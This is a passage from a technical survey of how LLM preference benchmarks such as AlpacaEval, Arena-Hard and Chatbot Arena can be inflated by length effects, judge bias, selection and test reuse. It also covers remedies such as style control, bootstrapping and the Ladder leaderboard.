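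The LC gain was 0.92 logits and the Arena gain was 0.14, an excess of 0.78. This is close to the 0.8 in the earlier worked example, where the whole gain was confined to the 805 prompts. Here, though, both the prompts and the evaluators differ between the two scores, so the excess could come from a prompt shift, a judge shift or both.

Other results in the SimPO paper suggest that a prompt shift is unlikely to be the main cause. Meng and colleagues also tested models on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical prompts and uses the same GPT-4 Turbo judge. SimPO raised Mistral 7B Instruct's Arena-Hard score from 12.6% to 21.0% and its raw AlpacaEval win rate from 14.7% to 34.8%. For a Mistral model with less prior training, the Arena-Hard score rose from 1.3% to 16.6% and the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 6.2% to 20.8%. Much of the improvement thus carries over to other prompts when the judge stays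 the same, as it would if the models had learned to write answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly. The training prompts also came from outside AlpacaEval. According to Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, the Gemma model was trained on a version of UltraFeedback labelled by ArmoRM, a reward model.

### Choosing settings on the reported test

Many preference-tuning results are also somewhat too high because researchers chose the training settings using AlpacaEval scores. Sun's method is DPO with an added penalty on answers that the original model would have given, and the penalty has several adjustable constants. The paper ranks the settings by LC win rate on AlpacaEval and reports the best one as the main result.

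For Llama 3 8B, the five best settings scored 46.35%, 45.14%, 44.47%, 44.28% and 43.52%, while SimPO scored 44.01% in the same study. The headline lead of 2.3 points therefore depends on choosing the best setting, and the fifth-best scored below SimPO. Even without any selection, two models scored on 805 prompts could differ by that much by chance. The result for Gemma is more robust, since all five settings scored between 76.84% and 78.22%, compared with 74.90% for the strongest rival.

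Zhao and colleagues went further, choosing which components to include, and the constants for each, largely by AlpacaEval results. They say they used downstream task performance as the validation metric for one sampling step. But they also scored every version with a second judge, Llama 3 70B, on the same 805 prompts. The table gives the LC win rates of an ordinary DPO model and of versions with added components.

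| Version | LC, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | LC, Llama 3 70B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 41.88% | 57.78% |
| + length normalisation | 44.27% | 61.37% |
| + mixed reference model | 47.45% | 61.91% |
| + adjusted warm-up | 48.52% | 63.37% |
| + contextual scaling | 51.66% | 63.94% |

The total gain is 0.39 logits with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 0.26 with Llama, so about two-thirds of it remains when the judge changes. The last component added 3.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo but only 0.6 with Llama. In a separate ablation, removing the mixed reference model lowered the LC score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 0.7 with Llama. A developer who had used only the Llama judge might have designed a different method. But the Llama results are only a partial check, because both judges scored answers to the same prompts and both influenced the choice of components.

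### Direct Nash Optimization and very long answers

SimPO keeps answers short enough that they need little length correction. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) independently rebuilds Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and publishes runs from 2024 that are a much harder test of the correction. DNO is named after the Nash equilibrium, here a model that no rival beats more than half the time. In theory DNO converges on such a model, but the practical version is not guaranteed to.

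In each cycle of the practical version, the model in training (the student) writes five answers to each prompt, and a stronger model (the teacher) writes a sixth. In the main runs, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also scored all six answers from 0 to 6. A program then formed pairs in which the preferred answer scored at least 5 and the rejected one scored at least two points lower. A one-point gap was enough when a student's answer beat the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. The student trained on these pairs and some from earlier cycles with the DPO loss, and the next cycle started from the resulting model. Each of the three cycles used a third of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts.

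Tsai and colleagues used AlpacaEval's prompts and length correction but replaced the judge with GPT-4o and the baseline with two models, GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613). Their scores are therefore not comparable with those on the public leaderboard, and the resulting rankings may not match Arena rankings as closely as the standard LC rankings do.

Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled (LC) win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.71% to 45.32%, above the 41.40% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Its answers grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters. Mistral 7B changed more drastically, and the table gives its win rates in percent.

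| Mistral 7B | Average length (characters) | GPT-4o: raw | GPT-4o: LC | GPT-4-0613: raw | GPT-4-0613: LC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1,375 | 5.47 | 6.77 | 18.66 | 18.40 |
| Cycle 1 | 2,424 | 10.64 | 9.94 | 35.12 | 33.62 |
| Cycle 2 | 5,365 | 13.45 | 13.62 | 40.17 | 38.67 |
| Cycle 3 | 7,506 | 18.53 | 18.44 | 37.85 | 38.20 |

The scoring rubric awards its last point for a concise answer, yet the student's answers became more than five times as long.

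In the third cycle, the LC win rate rose by nearly five points against GPT-4o but fell slightly against GPT-4-0613, although the prompts, the judge and the student's answers were the same in both comparisons. If the model had improved in general, it should have gained against both opponents. The gain against GPT-4o was 0.36 on the log-odds scale, and the same gain against GPT-4-0613 would have raised the score from 38.67% to about 47%. Tsai and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the training answers made the student write more like GPT-4o, and that the judge may score such answers differently when the opponent is GPT-4o.

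The length correction also changed the score surprisingly little. After the third cycle, the raw and LC win rates against GPT-4o differed by less than a tenth of a point, although the answers averaged 7,506 characters. Extra length may not have affected the judge at this extreme. But the scores would look the same if nearly all the answers were much longer than the baseline's, because the regression would then barely detect the effect of length.

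### Why the correction favoured a longer-winded model

Tsai and colleagues tested which parts of DNO matter by leaving them out one at a time, in runs separate from the main ones. Removing the teacher's answers from the training data hardly changed the raw win rate against GPT-4o, which went from 41.77% to 40.91%, but the LC win rate fell from 43.90% to 36.97%. The model trained with teacher answers wrote 5,324 characters on average, and the one trained without them wrote 2,648. The length correction therefore raised the score of the model with longer answers and lowered the score of the other model.

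This can happen because the regression fits the length coefficient φ separately for each model. GPT-4o's answers to the training prompts averaged under 1,500 characters, so answers of 5,324 characters are almost certainly longer than the baseline's in most cases. If φ is positive, removing the length term lowers the score. If the model's longest answers lose more often than its shorter ones, φ is negative, and the correction adds wins that the model would supposedly have had at the baseline's length.

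The model with teacher answers must therefore have had a negative φ, and the other model a positive one. The truncation attack on AlpacaEval similarly raised the LC win rate with answers that were too short.

A wider set of the DNO runs shows that a model's average length doesn't determine whether the length correction raises or lowers its win rate. The models in these runs are all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, scored against GPT-4o.

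| Training run | Average length (characters) | Raw | LC | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full procedure, five student answers per prompt | 5,324 | 41.77% | 43.90% | +2.1 |
| Three student answers per prompt | 2,700 | 41.37% | 45.96% | +4.6 |
| No teacher answers | 2,648 | 40.91% | 36.97% | −3.9 |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 3,207 | 41.99% | 35.17% | −6.8 |
| Full procedure, separate training scripts | 2,931 | 42.92% | 37.72% | −5.2 |

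The raw win rates lie within about two points of each other, which is no more than chance would produce, while the LC win rates span almost eleven points. The second and third runs have nearly the same length and the same raw win rate, but their LC win rates differ by nine points. Tsai and colleagues conclude that teacher answers are an important part of the method. That conclusion depends on the length regression, since the raw scores show almost no benefit from them.

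Some of the spread could be estimation error in φ. The raw and LC scores imply that length contributed an average of about −0.09 logits in the run with teacher answers and +0.17 in the run without them. If tanh(d/s), the scaled length difference in the regression, averages 0.7 in both runs, φ is about −0.12 in the first and +0.24 in the second. With a standard deviation of 0.4 in the scaled difference, 805 win-or-loss verdicts give φ a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could produce both values.

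But chance is probably not the whole explanation. The correction raised the score in all four runs that varied the number of student answers, and lowered it in each of five runs that used other training scripts and varied the minimum score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Random errors would be unlikely to produce that split. The two groups presumably differ in how the models vary their answer lengths. Comparing win rates among only the stored answers that are about as long as the baseline's could help to identify the difference.

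### Positivity and extrapolation

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that the LC win rate relies on positivity, a condition from causal inference that requires both treated and untreated cases among every kind of subject. For length control, this means that a model must give some answers longer than the baseline's and some shorter on every kind of prompt. If a model's answers are always longer, there is no data on how it performs at the baseline's length, and the regression has to extrapolate from the longer answers. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether positivity holds.

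The cost of extrapolating can be estimated. Write t for the scaled length difference tanh(d/s), t̄ for its average over the prompts and v for its variance. Near a 50% win rate, and leaving aside the instruction term and the penalty on φ, the standard error of the LC win rate is roughly

SE(LC) ≈ SE(raw) · √(1 + t̄²/v)

This is the usual formula for the error in a value read off a fitted line away from the middle of the data. If a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's, so that t̄ is near zero, the correction adds almost no error. With t̄ = 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the example above, the square root is 2.0 and the standard error rises from 1.76 points to about 3.5. The error would grow without limit as v shrinks, but in practice the penalty on φ prevents this.

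The formula assumes that the regression has the right shape. If the effect of length changes somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000 characters, a model that writes only long answers produces no data that would show the change, and the error could be larger in either direction.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened to one of their own models, a Llama 3 8B trained to imitate answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Training made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its LC win rate looked too high compared with its result on MixEval-Hard, a test of questions with known answers. The best model trained on this data scored 43.90% on that test, only slightly above the untuned model's 41.45%, while the best model trained on another of their datasets scored 49.10%.

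Another possible explanation is that the model, which had learned from answers by GPT-4 Turbo, scored well because it sounded like the judge, not because of the regression. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when positivity fails, which would fill the gap in the data. This would also help distinguish the explanations, because a judge that favours its own style should still favour it when the answers are as long as the baseline's.

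### Why the reported standard error is too small

AlpacaEval reports a standard error with each LC win rate, and it is surprisingly small. In the DNO study it was at most 0.26 points, while the standard error of the raw win rate reached 1.9. In *RainbowPO* it was 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 1.45 to 1.49 for the raw win rate. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the length correction makes the score much more precise.

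It can't have that effect in general. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the LC win rate equals the raw win rate when a model's answers are exactly as long as the baseline's, so the two have the same sampling error. When the lengths differ, the regression also has to estimate φ, which usually adds uncertainty. Tsai and colleagues describe the 0.26 as an error of the regression fit and refuse to use it to compare models.

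The figure may be so small because it is calculated from the regression's predicted probabilities, which vary much less from prompt to prompt than the verdicts they replace. The standard error of the raw win rate reflects the scatter of the verdicts themselves, which in the DNO study were wins or losses. If the standard deviation of the predictions is 7.4 points, dividing it by √805 gives 0.26. This measures the spread of the predictions but omits the scatter of the verdicts around them, which would account for most of the variation between one sample of 805 prompts and another.

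A bootstrap would give a proper sampling error without any new verdicts. Each round draws 805 prompts at random from the list, with repeats allowed, refits the regression to those prompts and computes the LC win rate. The standard deviation of the win rates over perhaps a thousand rounds is the standard error. For a comparison of two models, each round uses the same draw for both and records the difference between their win rates. This error reflects only the choice of prompts. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so nobody knows how much their scores would change between repeated runs of the same recipe.

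### One model as teacher, judge and opponent

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from that judge or a related model. The DNO study was highly exposed to it, because GPT-4o wrote the teacher answers, scored the candidates, was one of the two opponents and judged the final comparisons. In each cycle, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer in between 23% and 67% of the training pairs.

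Tsai and colleagues cite measurements by Li and others in which the average preference-leakage score was about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and 3–9% when the judge and generator were only from the same model family. These scores come from other models and tasks, so they can't be subtracted from the DNO results, but they suggest that the effect can be as large as the gains that preference-tuning papers report.

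Replacing the teacher partly tests for preference leakage. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B scored the candidates instead of GPT-4o. The 8B student then gained 8.4 LC points against GPT-4o, down from 13.6 with GPT-4o as the teacher, and 9.3 points against GPT-4-0613, down from 20.5. Preference leakage would produce this pattern, but GPT-4o may also just be the better teacher. The raw win rates against GPT-4o were almost equal, at 47.45% and 48.26%, so the smaller gain against that opponent depends mainly on the length correction.

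By contrast, Mistral 7B with Mistral Large as its teacher kept 9.5 of the 11.7 points it had gained against GPT-4o, and it did as well as before against GPT-4-0613. If leakage had caused most of the gains, they should have shrunk more.

Tsai and colleagues kept no record of which model wrote the teacher answers in these two runs, so GPT-4o may still have written them. GPT-4o also remained the judge. A cleaner experiment would keep the trained models as they are and have people, or a judge from another company, compare the answers again. The answers are already stored, so a new judge would cost very little.

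### Overlap with the training prompts

Contamination seems to have contributed little here. Tsai and colleagues searched their copy of UltraFeedback for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and found 13 word for word, ten of them at least 40 characters long. The search covered answers as well as prompts, so at most 13 of the instructions appear verbatim among UltraFeedback's prompts. If training had turned all 13 comparisons from certain losses into certain wins, the raw win rate would have risen by 1.6 points, while Llama's raw gain against GPT-4o was 12.75 points.

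The other tuning studies in this section also took their prompts from UltraFeedback, so their exact overlap should be similarly small. The search did not cover near copies, such as the same request with a different name or number. A model can learn from these almost as well as from exact copies, and they could be more common.

No one deliberately trained these models on the 805 prompts, so their results don't show how far deliberate training would raise the score. A researcher could test this directly with an inexpensive experiment. They would split the prompts at random into two halves and use the same recipe to train two copies of a model, one on preference pairs for the first half and the other on pairs for the second. Both copies would then answer all 805 prompts. Each copy's advantage over the other on its own half measures the prompt shift. The judge's biases would largely cancel, because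 both copies learn from the same kind of data and the same judge scores both. If the judge's verdicts on the two copies have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, averaging the advantage over both halves gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, small enough to detect a prompt shift of four points. Several training runs per half would be better, since a single pair of runs can differ by chance.

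## Chatbot Arena: training on data from the test distribution

Chatbot Arena has no fixed prompt list, because visitors type their own prompts and vote on the answers. Developers therefore can't memorise the questions or tailor answers to one judge model, but they can collect past prompts, many of which visitors repeat. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model gains from training on such data. Most of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They also estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8% of the data.

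### How votes become ratings

LMSYS, the group that created the site (later renamed LMArena and now called Arena), explains that it reveals the two models' names only after the vote. The ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' strengths, β, is the log odds that a voter prefers one to the other. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The published score is 1000 + (400/ln 10) · β, so one point is about 0.0058 logits, and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000.

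The regression assumes that a model's strength is constant, but the prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The operators also stop showing older models, whose ratings then rest on older prompts. In a simulation of this, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If D was removed before the second kind became common, B's rating still reflected its early wins, and the final ranking of the four simulated models changed. Fresh prompts prevent memorisation but make scores from different periods harder to compare.

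### Style control

LMSYS introduced style control on 28 August 2024. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + Σ_k γ_k · z_k )

where z_k is the difference between the two answers on feature k and γ_k is the effect of that feature on voters. Since the length difference is relative to the answers' combined length, twenty extra tokens count as 0.33 beside a 20-token answer and as 0.02 beside a 500-token one. The style-controlled score uses the β values from this regression and leaves the γ terms out.

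Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas the Arena estimates one set of γ values from all models' battles. A model that always writes long answers therefore can't get a strange coefficient, as seems to have happened in the Direct Nash Optimization runs. But all models get the same adjustment, even if voters value one model's extra length and only tolerate another's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length can accompany quality. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and better, and their regression can't separate the two effects.

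LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the list of features to include the number of emojis in an answer and its emotional tone, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

### Fine-tuning on Arena conversations

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, changing only the mix of training data. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own data on instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each run had about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or roughly 166,000 examples. They did not tune the settings for any of the runs.

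Singh and colleagues tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 English prompts taken from difficult requests by Arena users. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As a check from outside the Arena, they also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
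| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as "up to 112%", which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. That percentage depends on the choice of opponent. The gain is 1.18 logits, and against an opponent that the model initially beat 50% of the time, the same gain would raise its win rate to 76%, a relative increase of only 53%. The effect is large on either scale. The difference of 26.4 points is about nine standard errors, so luck with the 500 prompts can't explain it. Nearly three-quarters of the difference came with the first 30% of Arena data.

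Repeated questions could account for part of the gain. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere had received from the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20%. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word, and 9% did when near copies were included. If 9% of the Arena-Hard prompts also had near copies in the training data, and the model went from winning 23.5% of these comparisons to winning all of them, its overall win rate would rise by 6.9 points, about a quarter of the measured gain. Most of the improvement must then have come from learning something more general, such as what kinds of request Arena users make or what a good answer looks like.

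Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU results to mean that the gains are specific to the Arena, but MMLU is weak evidence for this. A base model learns most of what MMLU tests before fine-tuning, so a short period of training on conversations could make its answers much more helpful without changing its score. The accuracy also doesn't follow the share of Arena data, since the model with 30% did worst. A more informative test would have used open-ended prompts from another source, with the same judge and opponent. If the win rate had risen there too, the Arena data would have been better training data in general, perhaps because it contained better answers than the examples it replaced.

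### Arena-Hard is not the Arena

LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, objected to the experiment on other grounds in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that Arena-Hard is a static set of 500 prompts, with responses judged by a language model rather than by human votes, and concluded that there is no evidence for the claim of a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena.

They are right about what the experiment measured. Singh and colleagues defend Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings, but, as with AlpacaEval, such a correlation is weak evidence about any single model. A gain of 1.18 logits would be about 204 points on the rating scale, and it would be surprising if voters had seen close to that much improvement. When Meng and colleagues tuned Gemma-2-9B-it, its AlpacaEval gain was equivalent to 160 rating points, but the tuned model's Arena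 rating was only 24 points above the original's. In the same proportion, the Cohere model would have gained about 31 points. This is only a rough guide, because the training, the prompts and the judge were all different.

Singh and colleagues could have settled the matter by entering the fine-tuned models in the Arena, as they had already done with other Cohere models for a different experiment. With 3,000 votes for each fine-tuned model, a difference of 18 points would have been enough to rule out chance. They could also have paid annotators to judge all three models' answers to the 500 prompts. At the price Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers for *AlpacaFarm*, this would have cost around $450, or more if harder prompts take longer to judge.

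The same doubt applies to models that learn from a judge's preferences without seeing any Arena data. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a judge model written criteria they had derived from just 70 preference pairs. The criteria raised the score of a judge built on Qwen3-8B by 6.54 points, to 80.91%, on RewardBench2, which tests how well judges pick the better answer. They then had their judge label answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels using DPO.

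A judge's accuracy on RewardBench2 is weak evidence of how accurately it would score a model trained with that judge, because the benchmark's answers came from other models. Given the false gain in the AlpacaFarm experiments, people or an unrelated judge would need to confirm any increase in such a model's Arena-Hard score.

### Why style control leaves the gain in

A model that has learned what Arena visitors ask can win more often without writing longer answers or using more lists. Style control, like AlpacaEval's length correction, has no term for this. If the model's answers match its opponents' in length and formatting, the style terms are zero, and the extra wins can only raise β, the model's estimated strength.

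For example, suppose two models are evenly matched and a fifth of Arena prompts are puzzles. The developer of one model trains it on Arena data, which raises its win rate on puzzles from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else. It now wins 55% of all battles, and its rating rises by 35 points, with or without style control. In a company's customer-service chat, where perhaps 2% of prompts are puzzles, the same model would win 50.5% of comparisons, a gain of 3.5 rating points.

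Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the definition. Adaptive overfitting is a gain that disappears on new prompts from the same source. The puzzle training doesn't fit that definition, because its gain would persist with next month's visitors. Singh and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a model that improves on the Arena without improving in general. By that definition the puzzle training is mostly overfitting, though it does improve the model for people who like puzzles.

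Singh and colleagues give several reasons to expect Arena prompts to differ from those in other uses of chat models. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes work on long documents, and many of its visitors are software developers. A sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Still, these are requests from real people that a chat model should learn to handle, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole gain as an artefact. The gain is more of a problem for comparisons between companies, because a company with more Arena data can gain more from training on it.

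### Private variants and unequal data

Developers can also enter unreleased models in the Arena under code names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had 43 when the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks was included. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. The models' answers are sometimes wrong, so the counts are approximate.

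A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best one benefits partly from luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes, the highest score will be about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high on average. For 50 variants, the exact figure is 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 from an approximation that is somewhat too high, and LMArena puts the effect at about 11, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds to the score.

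Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about variants that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated such variants and reported gains of around 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The objection is fair, but it doesn't remove the effect. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest measured score will be about 47 points above the variants' average. True differences contribute 20² = 400 to the variance in measured scores and noise contributes 6.3² ≈ 40, so about 43 of the 47 points reflect higher quality and the rest are due to noise.

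This supports LMArena's argument that large gains from private testing have to come from better models, but only if "better" means that Arena visitors prefer them. If one variant is especially good at the puzzles visitors like and another at summarising contracts, repeated testing on the Arena will favour the puzzle solver. Collecting more votes will remove the four points that come from luck but not the other 43.

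Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 20 points either way, so the gap was noise, as LMArena noted in its reply. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

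Testing private variants also gives developers more data. A developer who serves a model through its own API sees every prompt the Arena sends to it, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data from their battles. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The Arena also showed some models far more often than others. In the data Singh and colleagues collected, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to about 34% of battles in a single day, compared with up to 3.3% for the model from Reka, a small company. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them.

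LMArena disputed the figures for open models, saying their share was 40.9%, while the paper had put it at 8.8%. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight models with restrictive licences. The two groups together had 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, at least twice as many as OpenAI or xAI.

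### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's use of the Arena had attracted attention before the paper came out. In early April 2025 its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, says that users were puzzled because they found it worse than lower-ranked models. The Arena entry was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the version Meta had released.

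The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles so that people could see what voters had preferred. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, they said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a customised model optimised for human preference. They also promised to add the released version to the leaderboard under its own name and to tighten their policies.

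Style control could have shown how much of the variant's success came from length and formatting. But no correction could have produced a score for the released Maverick, because voters had not seen that model's answers. In the Cohere experiment, by contrast, the researchers at least tested the model they had trained and described. Live prompts and human votes therefore do not guarantee that a score applies to the released model if a developer can enter a different one.

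### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the scores of all private variants, limit each developer to perhaps three at a time, retire open and closed models at equal rates, and show models more evenly. LMArena did not accept the limit or agree to publish every score. Instead, it promised to state openly that all developers could test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

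Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, though 2,000 may not be enough. If the 3,000 votes from private testing stay in the calculation, a score that was 13 points too high by luck will still be about eight points too high.

In July 2025 the operators also strengthened the filter that discards surplus copies of common prompts. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the filter applies to the top 0.5% of prompts by frequency and removes around 10% of all votes. Developers can therefore gain less by preparing answers to popular questions, but training on Arena requests in general is as useful as before. The same month, the operators improved their weighting scheme, which gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. The scheme keeps these models from dominating the regression but doesn't change who receives the data.

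Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 set stricter rules for unreleased models, which Meta's experimental Maverick would have broken. Developers must confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they intend to release, and Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the two differ. A developer who wants an early score must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score's publication, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

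The operators have also corrected for new biases among voters. Since March 2026 they have turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and since May they have counted the votes from these battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The regression now includes a term for each bias, which works in the same way as style control. The operators could add these terms only because they knew each answer's position and each model's company, but they have no comparable record of which models trained on Arena conversations.

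According to its September 2025 policy, LMArena still shared conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. It also still let each developer test several private variants, with no fixed limit, and withdraw a variant before its score appeared.

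## ImageNet, Kaggle and IFEval: old test sets checked against new questions

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much test-set reuse inflates scores. Some wrote new questions to match an old test, and others compared scores that developers could see with scores that the organisers hid until the end. In image recognition and prediction contests, reuse inflated scores very little. Some language models did clearly worse on new questions than on old ones, though in one case the new questions were also harder.

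### How much selection adds

In the earlier example, picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints on AlpacaEval overstated the winner's win rate by about 2.7 points. If errors are again assumed to be independent, the overstatement averages about 3.3 points with 20 models and 4.4 points with 100.

These figures are the standard error of 1.76 points multiplied by the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum never exceeds √(2 ln k). Picking the best of a million models would add only 8.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of r, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), so at r = 0.9 it is 1.0 point for 20 models and 1.4 points for 100.

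This arithmetic assumes that all k models exist before anyone sees a score. In practice, developers use the scores of one batch of models to decide how to build the next.

### Why feedback makes the error grow faster

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why the usual corrections for multiple testing fail when developers respond to earlier scores. If a developer chooses all the models in advance, the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

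2k · exp(−2ε²n)

where n is the number of test questions and scores run from 0 to 1. The error that this bound allows grows as √(log k / n), so testing many more models does little harm. But the bound holds only if the models are independent of the test questions. A model that a developer built in response to earlier scores on those questions isn't independent of them.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how feedback alone can let an entrant raise a test score without knowing the subject. Suppose a contest has yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and entrants learn only the total score of each submission. An entrant submits k sets of random answers, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The entrant then takes a majority vote among those sets on each question, which adds up their small advantages. The combined answers score well above 50% on this test but would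 score about 50% on any other.

With this attack, the error grows as √(k/n), much faster than √(log k / n). The table gives the approximate inflation, in points, for a test of 805 yes-or-no questions.

| Submissions | Best of k chosen in advance | Majority vote using feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 800 | 5.6 | 21 |

This is close to a worst case, since ordinary developers are trying to build good models. But a developer who merges the training data of whichever checkpoints scored best does something similar on a small scale. Each reported score reveals a little information about the test, even if the test is secret. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organisers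 acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to reveal less about the test data each time developers consult it. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method in which developers can query the test data only through a program. The program compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on the test data. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they differ, it returns the test average with random noise added. With n test examples, the program can safely answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the developer overfits no more than about n² times.

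The Ladder is simpler and suits a public leaderboard. The organiser compares each submission's score with the entrant's best published score. If the new score is better by more than a set margin η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, and the entrant learns only that the new one did not beat it by more than η.

This works because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times. With a margin of five points, an entrant sees at most about 20 improvements, however many models they submit. Their later choices can depend only on when those improvements came and how large they were. The feedback could therefore have led to relatively few models, and the bound for models chosen in advance can cover all of them. The error then grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no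 method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

A second version of the Ladder has no preset margin and instead requires a new submission to beat the old best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. On AlpacaEval, this would be about 1.8 points for two models whose results have a correlation of 0.5. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the majority-vote attack strongly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard, but on the Ladder it inflated them no more than luck among k random submissions would.

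Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. The rankings were nearly the same as those from Kaggle's own method. There had been little overfitting in this contest, so the result shows only that the Ladder does no harm. It may not be enough on small test sets, where *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets entrants severely overfit the leaderboard.

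The Ladder may also explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little damage even when no such rule is imposed. Developers who ignore small differences and use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with new images

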